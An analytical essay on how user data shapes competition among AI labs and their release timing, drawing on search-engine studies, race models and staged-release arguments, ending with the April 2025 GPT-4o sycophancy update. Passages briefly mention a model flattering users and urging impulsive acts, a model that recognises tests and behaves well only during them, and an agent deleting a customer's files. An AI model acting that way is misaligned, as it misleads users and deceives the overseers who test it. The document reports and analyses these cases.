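Ribera Martínez (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, changes in models over time, and the difference between across-user and within-user learning make competition in AI unlike competition between older platforms. One difference is that a new model can change what people ask for. Labs may have learned nearly all they can from requests for polite emails, but when agents become able to do a new kind of work, every lab has little data on how people want it done. In the table, this moves labs from 1,000 against 100 back towards 10 against 1. The old leader loses much of its advantage, and for a while a lead in users is worth more. This fits Arrow's conclusion that people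 learn from new problems.

Rivals can also copy what a lab has learned. Hagiu and Wright contrast software features, which anyone can see and imitate, with improvements hidden inside a company, such as how a call centre assigns its staff. An assistant's tone is the improvement with the best evidence, but it is also one of the easiest to copy because every reply shows it. The judgement an agent uses in long coding sessions is harder to copy, since a rival would need many such sessions to see it.

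A data advantage also costs money to maintain. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) points out that a marketplace such as Craigslist becomes more useful as people join, with little further effort by its owner. A firm that learns from data has to keep collecting and cleaning it, and often needs people to interpret it, as Meta needed annotators. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

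The record of AI labs so far fits this view better than the idea of one firm taking over. OpenAI has had far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic still became a leader in coding, so a large lead in data hasn't been enough to keep rivals out.

### Memory and the cost of switching

A lab's lead in users lasts only as long as those users stay, so it depends partly on how easily they can leave. A person can keep two assistants open and give the same request to both. In Cursor, a programmer could switch to another company's model without leaving the editor. If people are attached to the tool rather than the model inside it, the company that makes the tool gets the lasting advantage.

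Personal memory makes an assistant harder to leave. If it remembers a user's job, family and taste in writing, she would have to explain them again to a rival's assistant. Hagiu describes this as a switching cost that compounds, because each conversation adds to what she would lose. This protects a lab from rivals with slightly better models. For example, a user will stay if the memory is worth \$5 a month to her and a rival's better model is worth only \$3 a month more.

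But she may not need long to train a replacement. The model that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained adapted to a simulated user within 50 exchanges. If most of the value comes that quickly, an assistant's memory is like the data a thermostat collects about its owner, which hasn't kept competitors out of the thermostat market. She can also move much of that memory by asking her assistant to list what it has stored about her and pasting the list into another one. It's harder to move several years of project files and past conversations, or details she has forgotten she mentioned.

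Lock-in may be stronger for companies. In Hagiu's example, a business adapts ChatGPT to its own work, and the tool improves as employees use it. To keep those improvements when switching to Claude, the business might need its activity logs as well as its documents, and the logs contain both OpenAI's output and the employees' input. But Google's adapted Gemini probably gained most from Google's own code and documentation, and a customer could give its own equivalents to any supplier.

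Memory helps a lab keep existing customers, but it does little to win new ones, who arrive with no history. Since labs don't normally train on business data, what a lab learns from serving one company mostly benefits only that company. This makes $A$ small in the formula for customers' expectations, so a business has little reason to choose an assistant just because other businesses will.

Memory also differs from most reactions in that it can remain useful after a change of model. A note that someone is vegetarian is as useful to next year's assistant as to this year's. This gives a lab a reason to sign people up early, before a rival builds up its own memory of them, but much less reason to rush out a new model for people who already use its assistant.

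## What search engines show about the value of more user data

Web search is the best-measured case of a product that learns from its users. When someone types a query and clicks a result, the search engine records both. If most people who type the same words skip the first link and click the third, the engine can move the third link to the top. Many people type the same queries, so researchers can follow how the results for one query improve as clicks accumulate. Courts and regulators have also examined what Google's data is worth, because Google has about 90% of the market.

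Navboost, one of Google's main ranking systems, trains on 13 months of queries and clicks. Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much data, according to the US court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

Most studies measure the quality of results by click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result, and often count only clicks on the top result. This is a rough measure, since people sometimes click a link that turns out to be useless.

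### What Google's data would do for Bing

Popular queries have higher click-through rates than rare ones, but this doesn't prove that more data helps, because popular queries may also be easier to answer. Someone who types "facebook.com" is easy to satisfy, however little data the engine has. In *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He, Kannan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, tracked thousands of fairly new queries over time on two large search engines. Click-through rose by about 2 percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks. Comparing popular queries with rare ones had shown a difference of around 20 points, so most of that difference probably arose because popular queries are easier.

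Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to estimate how much Bing would improve if it also had Google's data. They took a random sample of 43,991 queries that did not appear in Bing's records for the previous year, and followed each for a year. They counted only changes in click-through that they could trace to a change in the top result, because the same query can attract different people over time. For example, people who search for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while later searchers may only want to check the date.

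They found that click-through rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of earlier searches for the same query, $n$:

$$\text{CTR}\approx a+0.0056\ln n$$

Each doubling of a search engine's data adds about 0.4 percentage points to its click-through rate, however much data it already has. The gain follows the curve $b\ln N$, where $N$ is the amount of data and $b$ is 0.56 percentage points. A leader with ten times as much data as a rival therefore keeps a small lead of about 1.3 points. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

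Estimates from other logs are similar. He et al. found a gain of about 2 points when searches increased from 300 to 1,900, compared with the 1.5 implied by the Bing estimate. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found in Yahoo's logs that going from 1 search to 5,000 adds 3 to 5 points, compared with the 6.1 implied by the Bing estimate. They also found that an engine learns faster from each search if it has personal information about the user.

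Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract more users, in an experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users \$10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for part of this group. Those users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

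The team then simulated a rule that gave Bing all of Google's click data, and Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. More generally, extra users generate data that improves quality and attracts more users, but this feedback added only about 1% to the effect of any other change. If a new default setting won Bing 10 points of market share, the extra data would win it about another 0.1. Experience with the product mattered far more. A third of the Google users who were paid to try Bing kept it afterwards.

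Allcott and colleagues call their data estimates more speculative than the rest of their work because the estimates depend on strong assumptions. One is that more data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order. Another is that new queries behave like established ones. Their experiment also covered only desktop users in the US.

The researchers have ties to both Microsoft and Google. The logs came from Microsoft's Bing, and three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. Microsoft benefits from evidence that data matters and Google from evidence that it doesn't, so these ties don't suggest an obvious bias.

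Google's expert at the US antitrust trial found an even smaller effect. He retrained Google's ranking systems on about as much data as Bing has, and attributed only 2.9% of the quality gap between the two engines to user data. The judge gave this little weight, partly because Google was still paying to store far more data than the experiment implied it needed. The judge also objected that Google's engineers had used that data for years to develop the ranking systems, a benefit that retraining the finished systems can't measure. This second objection also applies to the Bing estimate, which covers the effect of more clicks on Bing's existing software but leaves out anything Bing's engineers might have built with them.

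### Cliqz and the rare queries

The cleanest experiment comes from Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) had Cliqz keep its algorithm fixed and vary only how much of its past click data it used, from 0.1% to 100%. They divided a week of German users' queries from April 2020 into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 from each. Paid raters then scored the results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

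| Queries by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

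For popular queries, Cliqz could have thrown away four fifths of its data with almost no loss of quality. Raters also scored its results for these queries about as highly as Google's. Cliqz did much worse than Google and Bing on the two rarest groups of queries, which made up 74% of traffic. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's showed the same pattern. It levelled off at about 65% for the most popular queries, but for rare queries it was still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

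The way the team cut the data may have exaggerated the effect on rare queries. They multiplied each click count by the fraction they wanted to keep and rounded down. At the 50% level, a link with ten past clicks kept five, but a link with one past click lost it. A real engine with half as many users would have recorded about half of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues note that their method also understates the effect in some ways, since a real engine with less data would have had noisier counts and a less well-tuned algorithm.

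The 74% figure also depends on the size of the log. A query that appeared once among Cliqz's users that week might appear thousands of times a year on Google. On Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches a year made up about 39% of searches. As an engine grows, a smaller share of its searches are rare, so less of its traffic would benefit much from more data.

### Losing a leader's suggestions

Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese company that suggests searches as people type. It took some of these suggestions from a leading search engine and produced the rest itself. For 108 days, the company withheld the search engine's suggestions from a random group in a trial with over 2 million users. That group clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The team estimated that a drop of this size would reduce clicks on the top search result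 by less than 1%.

The loss also shrank, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think that the company's own system improved as it collected more searches, and that relying on the leader had been slowing that improvement. If so, the company made up half the difference in under four months. A start-up would have taken longer, since the company had about 100 million monthly users.

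The leader supplied finished suggestions, which depended on its algorithm as well as its data, so the 4.6% doesn't measure the value of data alone. This may also explain why an earlier version of the study, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), found losses on mainstream as well as niche topics, whereas Cliqz needed little data for popular queries.

### How a small average can hide large gains

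More data can improve results for rare queries a lot even when the average gain is small. Suppose 70% of searches are for popular queries, where more data adds nothing, and 30% are for rare ones, where it adds 4 points. The average gain is only 1.2 points. The logarithmic curve also implies that each extra search helps more when a query has had few searches. Going from 1 search to 10 improves the results as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but it takes 9 extra searches instead of 9,000.

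The companies also started with different amounts of data. Bing already had an enormous query log, so Google's data would mostly add more examples of queries Bing had received many times. Cliqz had received many of its queries only a few times.

The studies disagree about popular queries. The curve from Bing's logs keeps rising, while the one from Cliqz flattens. Allcott and colleagues fitted the Bing curve to new queries, few of which became very popular, and they acknowledge that applying it to popular queries is an extrapolation. The 1.3-point gain could therefore be too high for those queries.

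Even a small average gain could matter in competition. He et al. give an example in which existing engines satisfy 70% of rare searches and a new one could satisfy 60% without any user data. A gain of 2 or 3 percentage points would then be 20–30% of the gap between them. This is a good argument for the importance of data only if people switch engines over such differences, and most people in the Bing experiment didn't switch even when the results were in reverse order.

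### Making Google share its data

Authorities in the US and Europe have decided that Google's data matters enough to make the company share it. In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and user-interaction data, but no advertising data, under remedies that last six years (Fortune, 2025). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

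The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with rivals since March 2024. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months, which removed almost every rare query. The data was also four and a half months old on average when it arrived, and hardly anyone bought it. This low demand is weak evidence about the value of Google's full data, because the Cliqz results suggest that a small engine needs help with exactly the queries that Google removed.

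In July 2026, the European Commission rejected this method and ordered Google to share fresher and more detailed data. Google has appealed, arguing that the order would expose people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Google has a commercial reason to object, but the privacy risk is real. The data that would help rivals most is also the hardest to share safely, because a query that only one person has ever typed is more likely to identify them.

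### From search queries to requests for an assistant

People give assistants longer and more varied requests than they type into search engines, so two users will rarely paste in the same broken spreadsheet or describe the same dispute with a landlord. If data helps most with rare requests, and nearly every request to an assistant is rare, user data should be worth more to an AI lab than to a search engine.

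But a language model generalises much better than a click log. Clicks on one query help a search engine with that query and close variants of it, while a model that learns to handle one landlord dispute better may also improve at disputes with employers. A unique request can therefore add nothing new to the model's training. Di He and colleagues found a modest version of this in search when they grouped queries by the pages that people clicked. The 1.1 billion rare queries contained only about a tenth as many distinct aims. A lab with a few million users may already have seen most of the kinds of help that people want, so a rival's hundred million users would be less of an advantage.

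Generalisation greatly reduced the amount of data Google needed for ranking, but the remaining data was still valuable. According to evidence at the US trial, Google's older ranking systems, which memorise what people click, learned from up to a trillion examples. Newer ones, which rely more on understanding language, needed about a billion. Google built its language models LaMDA and PaLM without user data. Yet it kept the older systems, which were better in some respects, such as keeping results up to date. Navboost remained one of the most powerful parts of its ranking.

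An assistant's users also give it less informative feedback. Someone who clicks the third search result has preferred it to the two above it, but an assistant's users usually have nothing to compare a reply with. Bing's users clicked the top result in almost a quarter of searches, while Meta's users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. A conversation is therefore less useful than a search, at least as a source of ratings. Coding agents get feedback more like a search engine's, because programmers constantly keep or undo the agents' edits.

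AI users may respond more to quality than the people in the Bing experiment did, since they can easily try two models on the same task. Any improvement from user data would then win more customers than it does in search, strengthening the feedback loop between data and users. But they would also switch to a better model from a lab with less data.

Generalisation probably matters most for everyday requests, where models have already learned from many similar cases. For those requests, an assistant's learning curve should flatten sooner than a search engine's. New kinds of agent work are the likely exception, since models have few similar cases to learn from.

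The findings about search engines apply most directly to chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that looks up a plumber or a train strike has to choose which pages to use, and records of what people clicked can help it choose. The July decision makes such chatbots eligible for Google's data, which Google has to start sharing in January 2027 (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Their developers may use the data to improve search but not to train general AI models (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Unless Google's appeal succeeds, an eligible lab will be able to buy click data that it would otherwise have needed years to collect from its own users.

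## How the value of user data affects the release date

Each week that a lab delays a release for more testing, it loses a week of revenue and a week of user data on the new model. The value of that data shortens testing only to the extent that it adds to the loss from waiting. A simple calculation with invented figures can illustrate how large the effect might be, though it is not an estimate for any real lab.

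### A model of the testing decision

Each week of delay costs the lab profit of $\pi$ and data worth $d$. The new model has a serious fault with probability $p$, and releasing it with the fault would cost the lab $L$ in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. After $T$ weeks of testing, the chance that the fault is still there is $pe^{-\lambda T}$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly testing works. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, each week removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The lab's expected cost is

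$$(\pi+d)T+Lpe^{-\lambda T}$$

The lab should keep testing until the fall in expected losses from a little more testing no longer covers the cost of the delay. The best testing time is therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda Lp}{\pi+d}$$

as long as $\lambda Lp$ exceeds $\pi+d$. Otherwise testing costs more than it saves from the start, and the lab releases at once.

Setting $d$ to zero gives the testing time of a lab that places no value on user data. Compared with that lab, the data motive shortens testing by

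$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1+\frac{d}{\pi}\right)$$

Neither $L$ nor $p$ appears in this expression. A lab with more to lose from a fault will test for longer, but the data motive shortens testing by the same amount regardless of how much the lab has to lose.

Suppose that $p$ is 0.3, $L$ is \$2 billion and $\pi$ is \$50 million:

| Speed of testing ($\lambda$, per week) | Value of a week's data ($d$) | Weeks of testing | Chance of a fault at release |
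|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.58 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | \$5 million | 3.39 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | \$50 million | 2.20 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.82 | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | \$5 million | 0.87 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | \$10 million | 0 | 30.0% |

With fast testing, data worth a tenth of the weekly profit brings the release forward by a little over a day. With slow testing, the same data cuts 0.95 weeks from testing, more than half of the total, and data worth a fifth of the weekly profit eliminates testing.

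The number of weeks of testing lost can be a misleading measure of the danger, though. At the best testing time, the chance of a fault is $(\pi+d)/(\lambda L)$, so data worth a tenth of the profit raises that chance by a tenth, whether testing is fast or slow. The slow tester loses five times as many weeks, but each week would have cut the risk by a much smaller fraction.

In the formula, a lab could also release sooner without adding risk by testing faster. If it hired enough testers to raise $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.55, the risk would return to 5% even with the \$5 million data motive, and testing would take only 3.26 weeks. The data motive might therefore lead a lab to spend more on testing, at least where extra staff or computing power can speed it up.

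Software engineers have used a formula of this kind since 1980, with the cost of fixing bugs after release in place of $L$. Nagaraju and Fiondella tested it in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, using data from a project in which testers had found 397 faults. They updated the estimates as the data came in, as a real team would have to. Releasing as soon as the formula first allowed it would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time, because testers went on to find many more faults. Testing for about two thirds longer would have brought the extra cost below 1%.

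A lab can make a similar mistake if it overestimates how well its tests work. Suppose it believes $\lambda$ is 0.5 when the true figure is 0.25, perhaps because its model recognises tests and behaves well during them. With no data motive, it will release after 3.58 weeks with a 12% chance of a fault, not the 5% it expects. The \$5 million data motive would add less than one percentage point to that, so in this example overestimating the tests raises the chance of a fault much more than the value of user data does.

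Real testing also produces results less smoothly than in the model. Cutting the last day of a month of testing may change nothing, or it may cut short an evaluation that gives no result until it is finished.

### Which data a delay really costs

$d$ includes only the value of the data that an earlier release would add. The value of all the data a lab collects in a week would be far too high a figure, because the lab keeps collecting data from the old model while it tests the new one.

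Suppose a week's data is worth \$25 million, but the old model would supply four fifths of that value anyway. Then $d$ is \$5 million, and with fast testing the cut is 0.19 weeks instead of 0.81. The correction is smaller for a lab whose new product does something its old one couldn't, since years of chat logs, for example, contain few user reactions to an agent that runs a company's payroll.

The second correction is for data the lab already has. If the value of data grows with its logarithm, as the search studies suggest for clicks, one more week is worth about 22 times as much to a lab with 4 weeks of data as to one with 100:

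$$\frac{\ln 5-\ln 4}{\ln 101-\ln 100}\approx 22$$

This comparison covers only the first week. The newer lab's disadvantage from starting a week late shrinks quickly as it collects more data. Over half a year, the total loss from a one-week delay is about 9 times as large for the newer lab as for the older one.

Neither lab has any reactions to its new model yet, so both may be closer to the start of the curve than their age suggests. For either lab, the reactions collected in the first days after release are the most valuable. But a delay mostly postpones those days, so the lab loses only the benefit of learning from them sooner.

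The data motive is therefore strongest for a new lab with few users, especially if it also earns little. If both $\pi$ and $d$ are \$5 million, the data motive shortens testing by 1.39 weeks, the same as when both are \$50 million. For an established lab with large revenue, $d$ is probably a small fraction of $\pi$, because companies have reported modest gains in skill from user reactions. A lab that sells companionship could be an exception, since user data has improved tone more than skill.

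### When a rival might release first

The model so far leaves out competitors, who can increase what a lab loses by waiting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI succeeds. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

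If every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest team wins and chooses

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3. If enmity is only 0.5, it rises to 0.6.

A strong data flywheel would raise $e$, because the loser would have less data for its next model as well as fewer customers today. If the loser could buy data or copy the winner, $e$ would be lower. With $\mu$ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

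| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Halving enmity reduces the danger in every case here, and having more teams increases it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

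These are one-off races with a single winner, whereas AI labs release models every few months, and a lab that loses one round can win the next. The figures are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not for predicting how often a real lab will cause a disaster.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to formalizing the claim about user data. In its setup, each of two firms can deploy now, or run a private beta test and decide later. Deploying reveals whether an AI model is safe, while a beta test gives an imperfect indication. A firm that deploys alone in the first period gets a larger share of the market afterwards, partly because user data improves its model.

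Even if beta tests were perfect, so that deploying early taught the firms nothing extra, both might deploy early to avoid being second. This is more likely when their models have similar risks. Being first matters most if the rival's model also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the rival has nothing to sell. In some cases, each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

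Choi and colleagues assume the first-mover advantage and don't measure it. They attribute it to user data, switching costs, and AI models that help build their successors. Their results would be the same if user data contributed nothing and the other two sources made up the difference. The theory therefore shows only that the data race could cause premature deployment.

### Why the form of the advantage matters

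In the simple model, a small data motive has a small effect, but when firms race, the effect can be large. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, assumes that the first of two firms to release gets 70% of the market, however short its lead. A firm with no rival would release after 2.40 units of time, but competition brings this forward to 0.38. If the first firm gets only 51%, the same equation still gives about 1.68, so an edge of two percentage points over the rival cuts development time by 30%.

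The effect is so large because a firm gets the whole advantage by releasing a moment before its rival. Each firm therefore plans to release slightly earlier than the other, until releasing first with a poor model is no better than releasing second with a good one. With user data, by contrast, a lab that releases a day earlier gets one extra day of data, which is worth very little.

Other rewards for being first, such as press coverage or a large contract, can come all at once. A company that chooses an assistant for its staff may not choose again for years. Labs racing for these rewards could cut testing sharply even if user data were worthless, so two labs releasing within days of each other doesn't show that they were racing for data.

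Li Gan (2026) models a more gradual advantage in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs compete over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, relative to a given rival, by about 1.08. In the model, the labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early mattered half as much, they would take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe.

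User data could therefore have a large effect on development speed if it accounted for half of the advantage of arriving early. But Gan's model gives no evidence that it does, because customers in the model supply no training data. The 18 months and the 75% are also assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit the assumed speed.

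Labs that are behind may also respond differently from labs in front. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but a player who kept choosing it built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The experiment linked unsafe choices to players' early habits, their opponents' behaviour and a fear of falling behind, not just to their taste for risk. This fits the logarithmic curve, on which a lab with little data has the most to gain from another week. The players had no safety staff or lawyers to restrain them, so lab executives may behave differently.

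*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether one firm will stop developing if another does. When the danger is low, each of the two firms prefers to continue whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, this limits how far they go. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster.

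This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, but the firms are learning different things. Knowing that a rival is nearly as capable gives a lab a reason to cut safety, while seeing that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. A lab that wants others to test longer should therefore make its own delay easy to verify, but it has less reason to publish how capable its unreleased model is. (In Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the result applies more directly to pauses in development than to release dates.)

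### When release teaches more than waiting

A release can also reveal harms that testing misses. If it does and the lab can quickly withdraw the model, an earlier release can be better for everyone. The case for waiting depends on whether people can learn about these harms without using the product.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that may cause a disaster. They assume that society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how many industries have adopted it. If a disaster comes, some industries can't switch back. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest. When potential damages are large, faster technological progress is eventually a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it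 goes wrong.

In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. This supports caution over decades, but gives little support for delaying a release by a month, because four weeks without a disaster would lower the 20% to only 19.9%. The extra month would help if the lab spent it running good tests.

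Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms only appear through use. Suppose an AI system is worth 1 to society in each of two periods, but does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, which has a 40% chance. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Releasing it loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if it proves harmful, society can withdraw it, and if not, society can keep it. The expected total is

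$$1-0.4\times3+0.9\times0.6\times1=0.34$$

So release is worthwhile even though the system does more harm than good on average in the first period. If nobody could withdraw it, the total would be -0.38, and a full release would be a mistake.

When people learn about a system's harms by using it but nobody can undo its release, it may be best to release it to only some people at first. If the chance of harm is 30%, releasing to everyone in the first period would give an expected total value of 0.19, and waiting until the second period to release to anyone would give 0.09. Releasing to about 60% of people first would give 0.28, because it would probably reveal any harm while sparing the other 40%.

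The right assumption depends on the harm. A lab can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and it can't take those instructions back once someone has them, so there is a strong case for finishing the test before release. Excessive flattery is closer to Gans's assumption. A lab can test for it, but its effects on people may only appear over weeks of ordinary use, and the lab can replace the model if those effects are harmful. Gans gives a similar example from education, where an experiment may show that AI makes students lazier but miss how teaching later adapts.

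Models that anyone can download are harder to withdraw than models that run on the lab's own computers, so a lab that releases a model's weights has less reason to treat the release as an experiment. It also receives little interaction data from people who run the model elsewhere, so it should have a weaker motive to release early to collect data.

If a lab's agent deletes a customer's files, every lab can learn from the harm, but only the lab that released the agent gets the training data. The chance to learn from a rival's failures therefore gives labs a reason to let somebody else release first. Choi and colleagues find that this can produce too few early releases, especially when beta tests are poor and the firms' AI systems have the same risks. In their model, as the chance that an AI system is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the risk is high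 enough, firms correctly don't release at all.

### The firm's best date and society's

A lab's best release date can be wrong for society even if user data is worthless to the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. In the simple model, $L$ includes only the lab's own losses from the fault. But $\pi$ also leaves out some of the benefit to users, who usually gain more from a product than the lab earns from it.

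Suppose users gain \$150 million a week on top of the lab's \$50 million profit, and testing is fast. Ignoring user data for the moment, the best date for society depends on the total harm from a fault:

| Total harm from a fault | Best testing time for the lab | Best testing time for society |
|---|---|---|
| \$5 billion | 3.58 weeks | 2.64 weeks |
| \$8 billion | 3.58 weeks | 3.58 weeks |
| \$20 billion | 3.58 weeks | 5.42 weeks |

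At \$8 billion, society has four times as much to lose as the lab and four times as much to gain from each week of use, so both would choose the same release date. Choi and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a firm without competitors. At \$5 billion, the lab tests for longer than society would want.

With a total harm of \$20 billion and a data motive of \$5 million, the lab would test for about two weeks less than would be best for society. User data would account for only 0.19 weeks of that gap. The rest would arise because the lab doesn't pay for most of the harm. Making the lab liable for more of the harm would therefore lengthen testing much more than making user data worthless would.

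User data from an earlier release can also benefit society if it makes the assistant better. If the data only lets the lab take customers from an equally good rival, only the lab benefits, so it has a reason to hurry that society doesn't share. Data used to adjust the tone of companion products is a plausible example, since data that makes people spend more time with a product may not make them better off.

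### Getting the data without a full release

A lab can give a new model to a small share of its users, compare their reactions with everyone else's, and finish the remaining tests before releasing it more widely. Joshua Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for small experiments of this kind because they can reveal harms early enough to limit the damage.

For many purposes, a lab doesn't need reactions from all its users. Cursor takes up to two hours to release its Tab model and gather the data for a training step. If it released the model to only 5% of users, it could collect as many reactions in under two days. The delay would be serious for a method that relies on many quick steps, but not for a lab that wants one round of feedback before a launch.

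Under the logarithmic curve, early reactions are also worth the most. If a small release gave a lab half the value of $d$, the remaining data motive for a full release would be \$2.5 million a week in the fast-testing example. That would shorten testing by 0.10 weeks instead of 0.19.

A small release reduces some dangers much more than others. If a model gives bad medical advice, releasing it to only 5% of users prevents about 95% of the harm. If it helps with cyberattacks, one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm. Labs can reduce this second danger by choosing who gets access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a limited release in which only defenders get the newest model and attackers stay one generation behind. In that analysis, for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the limited release was better than a public one across the range of costs examined.

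But those defenders would mostly be organisations, and labs don't normally train on organisations' data. A release designed for security could therefore produce bug reports but few conversations for training. A lab that wants trainable data needs consumers who allow training on their data, or its own employees, who can give feedback on a coding agent while testing continues.

Competition may shorten these limited releases too. In Qi's model, a firm starts with a small release to learn about risks, but moves to a full release sooner when being first is worth more. A lab that mainly wants data has less reason to hurry at this stage than one that mainly wants customers, because a limited release already provides some data but doesn't reach most potential customers.

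## Testing when a model is updated often

Tests before a release cover only the version a lab releases, and labs often change that version soon afterwards. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). User data could therefore weaken testing even if it never leads a lab to release a model earlier, because a lab that keeps training on new user reactions can't repeat weeks of tests for every update.

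Training on live reactions also leaves little time to test each version. Cursor's five-hour cycle is long enough for automated tests but not for a week of expert probing.

Small risks can add up over many updates. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and a quick check catches half of these faults. Each update then has a 1% chance of letting a fault through, and the chance that at least one of $n$ updates does so is

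$$1-0.99^n$$

That is about 5% for 5 updates and 39% for 50. These invented figures probably overstate the danger of frequent updates, since a smaller change should be less likely to break something. But small changes can also hide a slow decline. If a check compares each version only with the previous one and allows a half-point drop, a safety score could fall by 10 points over 20 updates without failing the check. A lab can avoid this with little extra effort by also comparing every version with a fixed older one.

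An assistant's behaviour can change even between model releases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, which may explain some of the variation.

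### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account OpenAI published within days.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model and evaluates that model. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

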